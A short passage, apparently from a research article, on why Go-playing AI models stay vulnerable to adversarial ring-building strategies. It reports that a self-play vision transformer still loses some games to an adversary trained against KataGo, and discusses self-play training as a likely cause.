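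The vision transformer tests whether convolutional layers cause the error, since its attention can relate distant points in a single step. Tseng and colleagues trained it only on its own games, and it reached the level of strong professionals. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer when the transformer examined 512 positions per move, so convolution can't be the only cause. The researchers think self-play training is a likely remaining cause, because a network that plays only against itself may never meet an opponent that builds such rings on purpose. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would judge the rings correctly.
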